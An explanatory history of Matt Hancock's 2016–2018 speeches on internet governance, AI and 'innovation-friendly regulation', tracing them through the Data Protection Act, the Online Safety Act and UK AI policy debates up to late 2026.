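# Matt Hancock's speeches on AI and technology, 2016 to 2018

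## Hancock's posts and the record of his speeches

Matt Hancock is a British politician who worked on the UK government's digital policy from July 2016 to July 2018, first as a junior minister and then in the Cabinet. During that time, and in the last weeks of his previous job, he gave many speeches on the internet, artificial intelligence (AI) and work. He was enthusiastic about new technology in a government that had also begun to worry about it, and he argued that Britain could both welcome it and lead in writing the rules for it.

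Hancock entered Parliament in 2010 as the Conservative member for West Suffolk. UK Parliament's *Matt Hancock*, the official record of his career, gives the dates of his posts. From 8 May 2015 to 14 July 2016 he was Paymaster General and Minister for the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, where he promoted moving public services online. On 15 July 2016 he became Minister of State for digital policy at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport in Theresa May's first government. The department added "Digital" to its name on 3 July 2017 but kept the initials DCMS. May made him its Secretary of State on 8 January 2018. He held that post until 9 July 2018, when he moved to the Department of Health and Social Care. He is now best known for his time there during the Covid-19 pandemic.

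As a Minister of State, the middle grade of minister, Hancock worked under a Secretary of State. Until January 2018 that was Karen Bradley, who left to become Northern Ireland Secretary, as his old college noted in Exeter College, Oxford's *Matt Hancock appointed Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2018). The business department (BEIS), under Greg Clark, shared responsibility for AI. Hancock therefore did not have sole authority over much of what he announced in 2016 and 2017. His official biography, *The Rt Hon Matt Hancock*, gives his brief as broadband, broadcasting, the creative industries, cyber security and the tech industry. A 2017 conference biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Matt Hancock*, adds data, online safety and internet governance. Neither mentions AI, which presumably fell under data and the tech industry.

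After his promotion to Secretary of State, Hancock also spoke about newspapers and disinformation (Hancock, in *Matt Hancock on 'The Future of the Media'*, 12 March 2018), the arts (Hancock, in *Matt Hancock speaking at Createch*, 12 June) and children's safety (Hancock, in *Matt Hancock speaking at the NSPCC "How safe are our children?" conference*, 20 June).

Hancock liked to describe himself as the country's first Minister for Digital, but *Minister for Digital and the Creative Industries*, the government's page for the post, lists Ed Vaizey as its holder from 2014 to 2016, before Hancock, and Margot James after him. In *The Future of the Internet*, in September 2017, Hancock made the narrower claim to be the first "dedicated" Minister for Digital, though his statement to Parliament that March had given his title as Minister for Digital and Culture.

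He also presented himself as someone who had worked in the industry. In *The Seven Pillars of the Digital Strategy*, he told an audience of company directors that his first job was at his family's software firm, where he had worked on the Y2K bug, the fault in old programs that stored years as two digits and so could not handle the year 2000. He mentioned his industry background briefly in *Matt Hancock's speech on technology at the Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security*, and again in his speech at Davos.

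### The policies behind the speeches

The document he cited most often in 2017 was the government's Digital Strategy, which DCMS published on 1 March of that year. The government had meant to announce it in spring 2016 and held it back until after the referendum on leaving the European Union, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2017) explained. Bradley gave the launch speech, while Hancock (2017) made the written statement to Parliament. *UK digital strategy (2017)* sets out seven "strands", the word Hancock also used in that statement; in his speeches he called them "pillars". In October 2017 he went through them one by one and reported progress on each:

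1. Connectivity. The target was superfast broadband for 95 per cent of the country by the end of 2017, with a legal obligation to provide "decent" broadband to everyone else. The government was also paying for trials of 5G and full fibre.
2. Skills and inclusion. Together with companies such as Barclays, Lloyds and Google, the government promised more than four million places on digital training courses.
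3. The digital sectors. This meant help for technology companies to start and grow.
4. The wider economy. Ordinary firms were to make more use of digital tools, and a new Productivity Council, launched in July 2017, would encourage them.
5. Cyberspace. Here the government put both its Internet Safety Strategy, published in October 2017, and a cyber security programme costing £1.9 billion.
6. Digital government. Public services would continue to move online, and small suppliers would find it easier to win government contracts.
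7. The data economy. A new Data Protection Bill would bring British law into line with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Hancock placed the ethics of AI under this heading too.

Hancock's speeches are much better evidence of what the government had promised than of what it had done. In October he told the directors that the government and its partners had already "over-delivered" on the four million training places. Four weeks later, in *The Foothills of the Digital Age*, Hancock (2017) repeated the claim and said that more than two million places had been made available so far. Perhaps he meant that delivery was ahead of schedule.

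AI was a small part of the strategy. *The digital sectors*, its third chapter, promised £17.3 million in grants for university research on robotics and AI, as part of a plan to raise digital companies' yearly contribution to the economy from £118 billion in 2015 to £200 billion by 2025. Driverless cars received much more, with £100 million for test sites on top of more than £100 million already committed. But the strategy also announced an independent review of the AI industry, which turned out to matter more than the grants.

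When ministers spoke of AI in these years, they mostly meant machine learning programs, which find patterns in data and use them to predict or classify, and the chatbots and driverless cars built on them. In *Data Science Ethical Framework launch*, in May 2016, Hancock gave Siri and Google's automatic translation as his examples. Two years later, in *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*, he described an app that predicted flight delays. The large language models that now write code and prove theorems came later.

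The review appeared on 15 October 2017. Its leaders were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the technology division of the company BenevolentAI. The government had asked them how AI could best "thrive and grow" in Britain, so whether to restrain the industry was mostly outside their remit. They made 18 recommendations, among them an industry-funded master's programme, conversion courses for people from other fields, wider access to data (including data from publicly funded research), and a new role for the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science, as the national institute for AI.

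The most widely repeated figure was £630 billion. *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017) cites it as an existing estimate of what AI could add to the economy by 2035, assuming annual growth rises from 2.5 to 3.9 per cent. The government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), mentioned unlocking £630 billion but left out the 2035 date.

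Both the Digital Strategy and the review fed into a larger plan, the Industrial Strategy, which Clark's department led. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hancock compared the arrangement to Russian dolls: the 5G strategy sat inside the Digital Strategy, which sat inside the Industrial Strategy. The government's consultation paper of January 2017 had already identified AI as an opportunity. The final version, in November 2017, made AI and the data economy one of four "grand challenges", alongside clean growth, an ageing society and the future of transport. Ministers continued to present AI as a grand challenge, as does UK Government's *Unlocking the potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a web page explaining the investment to the public. UK Government's *AI in the UK*, a reply to a House of Lords committee, also starts from the Industrial Strategy. The strategy also provided the framework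 for "sector deals", agreements in which an industry and the government each commit money or action, including the AI Sector Deal of April 2018.

### The speeches and their texts

Most of the speeches survive as texts on GOV.UK, the government's website. *Speeches*, the site's guidance for civil servants who publish there, distinguishes transcripts, which are verbatim, from draft texts, which give what the minister was due to say, and speaking notes, which are incomplete. An archived copy of *The future of the Internet* (Hancock, 2016) is labelled a transcript of the speech "exactly as it was delivered". By contrast, *Matt Hancock's speech in Davos on Reimagining Policy-Making*, given at the World Economic Forum in January 2018, opens with "check against delivery", the usual warning that a speaker may depart from the script.

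The remaining GOV.UK texts are also official, and some show signs of the live event. In *Matt Hancock speaking at VivaTech in Paris*, Hancock offers in shaky French to continue in English. *Matt Hancock speaking at the Future of Work Summit* includes the phrase "elsewhere elsewhere in Europe", which looks more like a transcript of a recording than a prepared script. Still, an official text may be a draft, so it would be unwise to rest an argument on a single word of one.

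Both the speeches themselves and other sources support the dates. UK-IGF (2017), the organisers' report on the UK Internet Governance Forum, confirms that his second speech there was on 13 September 2017. On 16 October he said that the Hall-Pesenti review had come out the day before. On 17 October he said that a competition for 5G trials had opened the day before, and he had indeed opened it in his speech on the 16th. In his Davos speech, Hancock said that the Prime Minister would present the Digital Charter, the government's programme of norms and rules for life online, "later today". The government published the Charter on 25 January, which dates the speech to that day.

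UKPol, an unofficial archive of political speeches, is less reliable on dates. Its collection of Hancock's speeches, Hancock (2018), dates a statement on the takeover of the broadcaster Sky to 3 April 2018, but in the statement Hancock refers to deadlines on 6 and 13 February as still to come. UKPol is also the source for the text and date of his June 2016 lecture, *Speech on Technology and Innovation* (Hancock, 2016), so that date is a little less certain than the others.

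The government seems to have published no text for two appearances that bear directly on AI. One was Hancock's keynote at the first CogX, a London conference on AI. CognitionX's *CogX London* (2017), the organisers' announcement, gave the dates as 19 to 21 June. That was the week after London Tech Week, which Informa's *London Tech Week aims to become leading global festival of technology* put at 12 to 16 June. Seven Hills (2017), the agency that handled publicity for CogX, reported that Hancock closed the first day, and quoted one sentence. The trade publication DataIQ quoted more, but its reporter wrote that Hancock had brought up the National Living Wage and wrongly described it as a basic income for everybody, in work or not. The National Living Wage is a minimum hourly rate for people in jobs, and Hancock praised it as such a year later. It is impossible to tell whether he said anything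 about basic income at CogX, so only the words inside quotation marks in DataIQ's report are safe to use.

The other was an event on the ethics of AI held in December 2017 by techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. There are two independent accounts of it. Verdict, a business news site, described an on-stage conversation between Hancock and techUK's deputy chief executive, Antony Walker. Bristows' *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a lawyer's write-up of the day, called his appearance "a brief talk" and misspelled his name. The two accounts agree on the main point, the role of the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, so they are decent evidence of what he said about it, though not of his exact words.

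| Date | Event | Subject | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2016 | Data Science Ethical Framework launch | Use of data in government | Official text |
| 8 June 2016 | Keith Joseph Memorial Lecture, London | Technology and innovation | Unofficial repost |
| 17 November 2016 | UK Internet Governance Forum | Freedom and rules online | Official transcript, "exactly as it was delivered" |
| June 2017 (event announced for 19 to 21 June) | CogX, London | AI, society and jobs | Reports by DataIQ and Seven Hills |
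| 27 June 2017 | Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security, London | Effects of technology on jobs and society | Official text |
| 13 September 2017 | UK Internet Governance Forum, London | Responsibilities of internet platforms | Official text |
| 16 October 2017 | All-party parliamentary group on the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Skills and infrastructure | Official text |
| 17 October 2017 | Institute of Directors | The seven pillars | Official text |
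| 15 November 2017 | Times and Sunday Times Tech Summit | Progress on the seven pillars | Official text |
| December 2017 | techUK event on AI ethics | The planned data ethics centre | Reports by Verdict and Bristows |
| 25 January 2018 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Government, regulation and ethics | Official text, "check against delivery" |
| 26 April 2018 | AI Sector Deal launch, Imperial College London | Support for the AI industry | Official text |
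| 24 May 2018 | VivaTech, Paris | AI and international cooperation | Official text |
| 14 June 2018 | Future of Work Summit, London | Automation and employment | Official text |
| 20 June 2018 | NSPCC conference | Children's safety online | Official text |

Hancock spoke more often than the published record shows. The University of Cambridge announced him as a speaker at a conference on AI in July 2017, but no text has surfaced. Publishing rules may explain the gaps. Under GOV.UK's current guidance, departments should publish a speech only if they expect strong public interest in the whole of it, or if people need it to follow a policy. If similar rules applied in 2017, the department chose which speeches to publish, and probably favoured occasions when it had something to announce.

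UK Parliament published the oral evidence Hancock gave to the House of Lords committee on AI, along with the testimony of the other witnesses. The next year, *Margot James' speech at the Government Innovation Conference* quoted his evidence on the need for "champions for the technology" inside government, working next to people who knew how policy was made.

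## The internet speeches and the "Wild West"

Hancock set out his view of the internet most fully on 17 November 2016, at his first UK Internet Governance Forum as a minister. The forum, modelled on one run by the United Nations, brings together companies, officials, engineers and campaigners. He began by describing the view he wanted to reject, that nobody can govern the internet or should try to.

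### Liberal, not libertarian

Hancock called the internet a great force for freedom and argued that a change of this size always takes some getting used to. He gave the example of "email rage", from the days when people had not yet learned how to write and answer emails. He said Twitter had given more people a voice but also increased abuse, and that Tinder, Uber and Amazon improved people's lives overall but needed "careful handling".

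He saw no need for a new theory to deal with this, because people have had to balance freedom against the harm it can cause for as long as they have lived in communities. He said the internet should be "liberal, not libertarian". By libertarian he meant the attitude that people do best without rules. His idea of liberal came from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, who described liberty as "social freedom", secured by "the equality of restraint". Everyone accepts the same limits on harming others, so everyone is protected from harm. Online, Hancock took this to mean protection against theft, harassment, child pornography, incitement and terrorism.

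He then argued that Britain's existing limits on speech should not count as censorship when they are applied online. Britain bans incitement to racial hatred and lets people sue for libel, and no one can credibly call it a repressive regime for doing so. He said the law applies equally online and offline because "what matters is the substance, not the medium".

This is a good reply to people who think that any rule online is an attack on free speech, but a much weaker one to the claim that the internet is ungovernable. The police or the injured person can usually take action against someone who speaks offline, but an online speaker may be anonymous or abroad, so the government often has to ask a company to act instead. The law on incitement or libel does not settle how much a company should do about what its users say.

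Hancock also worried that technology was spreading faster than society could agree norms, or shared expectations of how to behave, and he thought the public would turn against it if the gap kept growing. He argued that Britain could not slow down innovation that was happening all over the world, so it had to get quicker at making norms. He did not expect most of these norms to come from legislation, which was "national and slow-moving" and would never be the perfect tool. He gave copyright and age checks for pornography as areas for law, but the government relied on voluntary cooperation to remove terrorist and child abuse material. He thought the wider rules should come from "a parliament of society" in which governments, businesses, engineers and users all had a voice, and that they would be more legitimate still if countries agreed on them together.

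### The internet comes of age

At the Margaret Thatcher Conference in June 2017, Hancock attributed the opposing view to "a libertarian dream" that the internet had developed around, in which people would be at their best without rules. He said this was true of most people but not everyone, both online and offline.

When he returned to the Internet Governance Forum on 13 September 2017, Hancock compared the internet to a growing child. As an adolescent it had "bridled against constraints" and taken risks, which he clearly liked. But he now wanted the internet, and "the big players on it", to grow up and take responsibility. As in 2016, he divided the work among industry, government and the public, but he put more weight on the platforms, which he said had a moral duty to act against abuse on their sites. He also promised a code of practice setting out what social media companies had to do.

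The code was to be part of the Digital Charter, which the Queen had announced earlier that year. Hancock described two main parts, one on safety and one on a fair online economy, which covered copyright and the finances of the news industry. Data ethics came under the Charter too. According to the government's *Digital Charter* (2018), some of the norms would come through changed expectations, others through new standards or new laws.

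Despite its name, the Charter gave nobody any legal rights. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, complained about this in a debate on 5 March 2018, saying that the Charter only suggested that companies follow best practice, and asked for a bill of data rights. Hancock answered that the Data Protection Bill, which MPs were debating that day, already strengthened data rights. Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Matt Hancock contributions to the Data Protection Act 2018* reproduces the exchange from Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

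Hancock ended the September speech with the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's point that "where there is no law there is no freedom", which is much the same as Burke's. He added an argument about national advantage. Nobody had yet worked out the balance between freedom and responsibility online, he said, so the country that set the rules well would gain "a massive advantage", and the rest of the free world could copy it. His precedents were the common law and the standard railway gauge. He also called the internet "a British invention", which is an exaggeration even by the history he had just given, in which a British experimental network linked up with one developed by the US Department of Defence.

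He never quite said what the advantage would be, and events in 2018 did not help his case. In March he told MPs that he expected companies around the world to follow the EU's GDPR, because anyone doing business with EU citizens had to. That suggests a rule's influence depends heavily on the size of the market behind it, and Britain was leaving the bigger market. Going first can also mean making mistakes that other countries learn from. Germany had acted early with a law requiring social networks to remove hate speech within 24 hours. By May it was revising the law after complaints that companies were blocking too much, according to the BBC's *New internet laws pledged as social media firms snub talks*.

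### The "Wild West"

The phrase "Wild West", now the one most associated with Hancock's internet policy, does not appear in these three speeches or in his speech to the Oxford Media Convention on 12 March 2018. In that speech he again talked about adolescents, this time ones who "moved fast and broke things" and were starting to accept a duty of care. Two days later he told MPs that he was ready to legislate on the transparency of platforms but hoped it would not be necessary, since the companies could act voluntarily much sooner than Parliament could pass a law (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

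That weekend *The Observer* published a whistleblower's account of Cambridge Analytica, a political data company. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge, had surveyed about 270,000 Facebook users and through them obtained data on some 50 million people. The data then allegedly went to Cambridge Analytica for use in election campaigns. The company denied wrongdoing.

Hancock answered questions about it in the Commons on Monday 19 March. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *50 Matt Hancock debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media*. Vicky Ford, a Conservative, asked how he would work with other governments to make sure there was "no wild west or evil east" in the use of personal data. He replied that the "wild west" of digital companies that flout rules was over. This is the earliest firm date for his use of the phrase, but he had probably used it before, because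 he introduced it with "I have said". Later in the session he said he meant applying to the online world the liberal values that support freedom "but not the freedom to harm others", which was the argument he had made in 2016, before he had a phrase for it that suited headlines.

He was less definite later that week. According to HuffPost UK's *MP Matt Hancock Demands More Control Of 'Wild West Free-For-All' Internet Companies*, he told MPs that the free-for-all "has got to come to an end" and called the affair a turning point. He said on the radio that Parliament, not companies, should set the balance between privacy and innovation. In response to complaints that his own app, Matt Hancock MP, was harvesting its users' data and photos, he said that he had strengthened its privacy settings.

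By 18 April he had told Channel 4 News that the "era in which we ask nicely is over" (*Culture Secretary Matt Hancock on Facebook*, 2018). On 20 May he announced new laws. The government's press release, *New laws to make social media safer*, quotes him on the need to address "the Wild West elements of the Internet through legislation". His department and the Home Office were to write a White Paper, a formal statement of planned legislation, by the end of the year.

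In a BBC television interview the same day, Hancock admitted that only four of the 14 companies he had invited to talks had come, which he said had given him "a big impetus" to legislate. He was particularly annoyed with less prominent platforms such as musical.ly, a video app that later became part of TikTok. He said Facebook, Google and Twitter got all the complaints, while companies like musical.ly had more than a million users and had not shown up. Silicon UK's *UK Government Pledges To Tackle “Wild West” Internet* also reports his description of the old case for voluntary cooperation, which was that ministers would achieve more if they kept the lawyers out of it. He had made a similar case himself in March.

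Hancock had given up on polite requests a month before he told this story, so the empty chairs can't be the whole explanation. He also had the results of a public consultation, in which six in ten respondents had seen inappropriate or harmful content online, four in ten had suffered abuse, and four in ten said social media companies had not taken their concerns seriously. Tom Watson, Labour's shadow culture secretary, called it "embarrassing" that the companies did not take Hancock seriously enough to meet him, and said the government had wasted its chance to get tough in the Data Protection Bill.

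Hancock again did not use the phrase when he spoke to the NSPCC, the children's charity, on 20 June, though he did warn against letting the internet become "a free-for-all". He argued that social media platforms are in effect public spaces, and that whoever owns a public space owes a duty of care to the people invited in.

That month he also dismissed the idea that technology companies were too global or too fast-moving to regulate. Nobody says that about oil or cars, he said, according to PoliticsHome's *Culture Secretary warns tech giants*. He thought international agreement would be better, but that Britain could act alone. In 2016 he had argued that national legislation would always fall short because of the internet's speed and global reach. A year and a half later he held to the same principle but was much more confident in national law.

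### The Open Rights Group's objection

Digital rights campaigners saw the "Wild West" as an excuse. Open Rights Group's *Matt Hancock has no right to complain about the internet* argued that Britain had had data protection laws for decades, and that if those laws were weak or unenforced, the blame lay with the government that wrote them and appointed "the sheriffs". The group also accused the government of deliberately making things worse. It said that during the GDPR negotiations Britain had opposed fines of 4 per cent of turnover and tried to weaken the definition of consent.

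Hancock gave a very different account, telling the Commons on 19 March that the government had supported the GDPR "very strongly" at European level. Both accounts could be true, since a government can fight parts of a law while it is being drafted and back the finished text. But his statement was too general to rebut the charges about fines and consent. He had not handled the negotiations himself, because the EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, before he came to DCMS.

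His better defence was the Data Protection Act 2018. It gave people a stronger right to have their data deleted, a right to move it from one company to another, and a right to know when someone had breached it. It replaced what he called the "tick-box approach" to consent. It also let the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, carry out compulsory audits and impose much larger fines.

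In October 2018 the Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 for its part in the Cambridge Analytica affair, the most she could impose under the old 1998 Act (Meyer, 2018, *A Facebook Fine for the Cambridge Analytica Scandal May Not Be Big*). The new maximum was £17 million or 4 per cent of global turnover, according to Computer Weekly, and for Facebook 4 per cent came to about £1.1 billion. The Open Rights Group was therefore right that a law already existed, and Facebook had broken it, but Hancock was right that the law was too weak to deter a company of that size. Enforcement was also slow. In March 2018, while the Commissioner was still waiting for a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica's computers, Hancock admitted that the system "isn't good enough", Press Gazette reported.

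Some critics thought the new Act was still too soft. Dominic Grieve, a former Conservative attorney general, told the Commons that the penalties were not "anything like draconian enough". Hancock partly agreed, saying that 4 per cent of turnover might be too little for a company whose whole business was processing data. Labour wanted consumer groups to be able to sue on behalf of everyone affected by a breach who had not opted out. Hancock refused, arguing that a law about consent should not sign people up to a court case without asking them, but he promised a review. In *PI calls for urgent action following UK Parliament 'fake news' report*, Privacy International later regretted that Parliament had not used the Act to regulate profiling by political parties, which was a major part of the scandal.

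The Open Rights Group's strongest example was an exemption for immigration, which let the Home Office refuse people's requests to see the data it held on them. The Law Gazette reported that the Bar Council and other legal bodies objected. Hancock defended the exemption as a way to stop a minority from abusing the law to undermine immigration controls. When Joanna Cherry, a Scottish National Party MP, cited legal advice that it went beyond what the GDPR allowed, he replied that "there are always legal opinions about everything". In 2021 the Court of Appeal found the exemption unlawful in a case the Open Rights Group helped bring.

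### Speech that is legal but harmful

The rule that the same law applies online and offline is easy to apply to a death threat, which is a crime in both places. It is much harder to reconcile with the May 2018 plan, which covered "both legal and illegal harms", such as cyberbullying. Much bullying is lawful. If people may say something cruel in the street or print it in a newspaper, a law that makes a website remove the same words treats online speech more strictly.

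The Digital Charter gave Hancock some room to ask for more than the law requires, because it promised the same "behaviour" online as offline, as well as the same rights, and people offline expect better behaviour than the law demands. A pub landlord can throw out a customer for being vile to the others, but that is the landlord's choice. A building owner's duty of care to visitors mostly covers physical dangers, like a broken stair, and has little to do with what visitors say to each other.

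The principle of "the same as offline" also leaves open which offline rules to apply, because they differ by publisher. In his Oxford speech, Hancock imagined a broadcaster, a newspaper and an individual posting the same video. The broadcaster would answer to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the newspaper to IPSO, the press's own complaints body, but no media regulator would cover the individual. He meant this to show a gap in the rules. The principle works better for children, whom the law already protects from things that adults may buy or watch.

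Hancock left DCMS in July 2018, so other ministers finished the White Paper. *Online Harms* appeared in April 2019 and proposed a legal duty of care for online companies, with a regulator to enforce it. The bill that went to Parliament in 2022 would have required the largest platforms to state how they would treat certain material that was legal but harmful to adults. Free-speech campaigners and some Conservative MPs feared that companies would delete lawful speech as a precaution, and in November 2022 the government dropped those duties.

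The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It requires platforms to deal with illegal content and to protect children from some lawful content, including pornography and material that encourages self-harm. For adults, the largest platforms must offer tools to filter what they see and must apply their own terms of service consistently, which Hancock had called for in 2018. On lawful speech between adults, the Act is closer to his 2016 speech than to the plan he announced as Secretary of State.

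Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children in July 2025, but the extra duties on the largest platforms were not yet in force at the start of 2026. Ofcom's early fines went mainly to smaller companies. In December 2025, for example, it fined a pornography company £1 million for not having proper age checks. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X, a much bigger company, after people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people.

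Ofcom has found it harder to enforce the rules against companies abroad. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court, and its lawyers said it would not pay.

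## Speeches on regulation, innovation and jobs

Hancock looked for a middle position on AI, as he had on the internet. At CogX in June 2017, he said that some people wanted the government to get out of the industry's way, while others thought AI was too risky for that. "I reject those extremes," he said, according to DataIQ's *AI v jobs*. He believed that every area of life had a framework of "good, decent behaviour" that left room for disruptive new industries. His example was fintech (financial technology, such as payment apps and online lending).

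Lawson argued for the hands-off view in *These are the droids you're looking for*, written for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. He recommended "permissionless innovation", under which companies may launch new products without asking first. He also wanted a £5 million government office solely to remove barriers to AI. He thought the British government leaned by default towards the precautionary principle, which requires companies to show that their products are safe.

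Those two positions are far apart, and Hancock's surviving remarks from CogX do not show where he stood between them. That October, according to WiredGov, he said that limiting AI's risks was often a matter of norms and informed public debate rather than regulation. He was more specific at Davos in January 2018.

### Innovation-friendly regulation

Hancock argued at Davos that governments should use technology in all their dealings with citizens, that economies needed "smarter regulations", and that societies needed strong ethical frameworks. As an example of government use of technology, he cited Britain's Government Digital Service, which had put public services online and, he said, helped to save taxpayers billions. He said governments should next adopt AI and other new technologies themselves.

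Hancock's second proposal was "innovation friendly regulation", meaning rules that let companies test and sell new products while still protecting the public. He said start-ups struggled in their early years because they had to comply with rules written long before the digital age. He said regulation must support innovation "right across the board" and offered this as a mantra for every government and regulator.

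His main example was the regulatory sandbox at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, lenders and other financial firms. He said it let businesses test products on real consumers without meeting the usual requirements. He called this "win-win" because start-ups got better market testing and consumers got products with safeguards built in.

The sandbox was stricter than this suggests. The FCA opened it in 2016, and firms had to apply with a product and a plan for testing it. The FCA accepted only firms whose product was new, could benefit consumers and needed a live test. A firm without a licence to offer financial services got a restricted one that covered only the test. The firm and an FCA case officer then agreed how many customers would take part, how long the test would run (usually a few months), what the firm would tell customers and how it would wind the test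 down. The FCA could waive one of its own rules or promise not to take enforcement action, but it could not set aside an Act of Parliament. Under its standards, ordinary customers kept their right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and to claim from the national compensation scheme if the firm failed.

There is decent evidence that the sandbox helped firms. In its first review, in October 2017, the FCA reported that about 90 per cent of the first group had moved towards a wider launch, and that at least 40 per cent of those that finished their tests had attracted investment. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because the FCA had picked promising firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later compared firms that entered the sandbox with firms that did not, and found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 per cent. Neither result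 shows that customers got better products, which was the other half of Hancock's "win-win".

He also said that the Information Commissioner was taking the same approach to big data and the Civil Aviation Authority to drones, and that Amazon had praised the aviation regulator. Amazon had made a trial delivery by drone near Cambridge in December 2016, but no regular service followed, and in 2021 the company cut much of its British drone team. A regulator can let a company test whether its product works but cannot make it profitable. Drones also put passers-by at risk without their agreement, whereas people who try a new savings app have chosen to take part.

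The last part of the proposal was the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, initially £10 million, which pays regulators to run experiments like these. It addresses an incentive problem, since regulators take the blame when a product they allowed hurts someone and get little credit when one succeeds. The fund has outlasted several governments. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords that it was still paying for pilots and sandboxes. She gave the example of the medicines regulator, which was developing an AI tool to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients.

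### When rules and innovation conflict

Lloyd was answering a debate on whether Britain needs a general AI law (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Several peers took Hancock's side without mentioning him. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, said it was false that a country must choose between regulation and innovation, and that telecoms regulation had enabled that industry to grow. Lord Black, deputy chairman of the Telegraph's publisher, gave a more recent example. Britain's competition regulator had just imposed binding conditions on Google's search business, and Google had stayed in the country and responded by giving publishers more control over their work worldwide.

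Lord Young of Acton, also a Conservative, disagreed. He thought more red tape would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments and would punish "scrappy upstarts".

Both sides can be right, because they have different rules in mind. Telecoms regulation let many companies into the market by forcing a former monopoly to open its network to rivals. A rule that demands the same paperwork from every firm favours large companies over small ones, because a firm of five people feels the cost far more than a firm of 50,000. Rules can also help when customers cannot judge a product themselves. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made this point to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, saying that Britain would benefit from AI only if people "adopt it with trust" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

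None of this shows that Hancock's mantra applies "right across the board". It doesn't help regulators deal with products whose whole purpose is to cause harm. For example, the government has banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, and supervised testing could not have made such a product acceptable.

The sandbox suits finance because a firm can cap the number of customers and the harm is mostly lost money, which compensation can put right. A test of a powerful AI model would be much harder to contain if the developer then let anyone download the model, because nobody can recall the copies.

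The government's planned regulating for growth Bill, announced in May 2026, would let ministers create sandboxes across the whole economy. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned that after a successful test, ministers could permanently switch off the relevant law. He called this a possible "Henry VIII power grab", after the king who claimed the right to make law by proclamation. The FCA's sandbox never switched off laws permanently.

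### UK law on AI in 2026

At the start of December 2026, Britain still has no general law on AI. Companies that use it must obey the laws that apply to everyone, including data protection, equality, consumer rights and product safety laws. Narayan told the human rights committee that these laws apply to AI just as they do to older statistical methods. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who had criticised the Digital Charter in 2018, replied that the technology might not be radically new but its impacts were.

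Regulators mostly check compliance after a company has released a product. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, contrasted this with medicines, which need approval before release. Narayan's best example of an advance requirement was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions an organisation must meet before letting software make certain decisions.

Parliament has also filled specific gaps. The Online Safety Act covers services where users interact with each other or search the web, so it missed some chatbots that offer neither. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told MPs in May that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers apply the rules on illegal content to those chatbots.

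Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body, to test the most capable models. It has tested more than 30, often before release, with the voluntary cooperation of developers. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said in the June debate that the institute has no basis in statute, so a future government could quickly close it. In 2024 the Labour government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no such bill. Lloyd explained that AI has too many uses for one law and that existing regulators know their own sectors best. Most of her speech was consistent with Hancock's views. In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

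The government's position began to shift that autumn. In September a spokesperson said ministers "should not assume" existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The next month Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Much depends on the detailed regulations, which ministers have not yet written.

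On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read part of a letter from the AI Security Institute to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the Commons select committees. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it. Burnham said humans had to stay in control of the technology, but he still did not commit to an AI Bill. He wants the G20 countries to agree common safeguards first, at their summit in November 2027, and has set no timetable for a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

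### The slowest change we will see

The institute's letter was about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Hancock had a simpler version of this idea in 2017, and it was his main reason for thinking AI different from earlier technologies. He told a parliamentary group that October that investing in digital networks or AI had "exponential" effects, whereas people had thought of consumption as a one-off and capital investment as additive. At the launch of the AI Sector Deal in April 2018, he explained this by comparing AI with an apple and a bridge. An apple is gone once eaten, and a bridge adds about the same benefit each year, but AI keeps improving, so its benefits compound.

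The difference is large over time. Suppose a bridge saves drivers £1 million a year, or £10 million over ten years. A program that saved £1 million in its first year and then improved by 20 per cent a year would save about £26 million over the same period, including more than £5 million in the tenth year.

From this he drew his favourite line, that today's pace of change is the slowest that people will see for the rest of their lives. He had been much less sure in June 2017, when he wondered aloud whether a child born in 1820 had lived through more change than one born in 1970 or 1980 would. In October 2017 he said the line was "probably" true, three months before Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said much the same at Davos in January 2018. By 24 April 2018, in *Matt Hancock speaking at the Change Makers Summit*, he had dropped the "probably".

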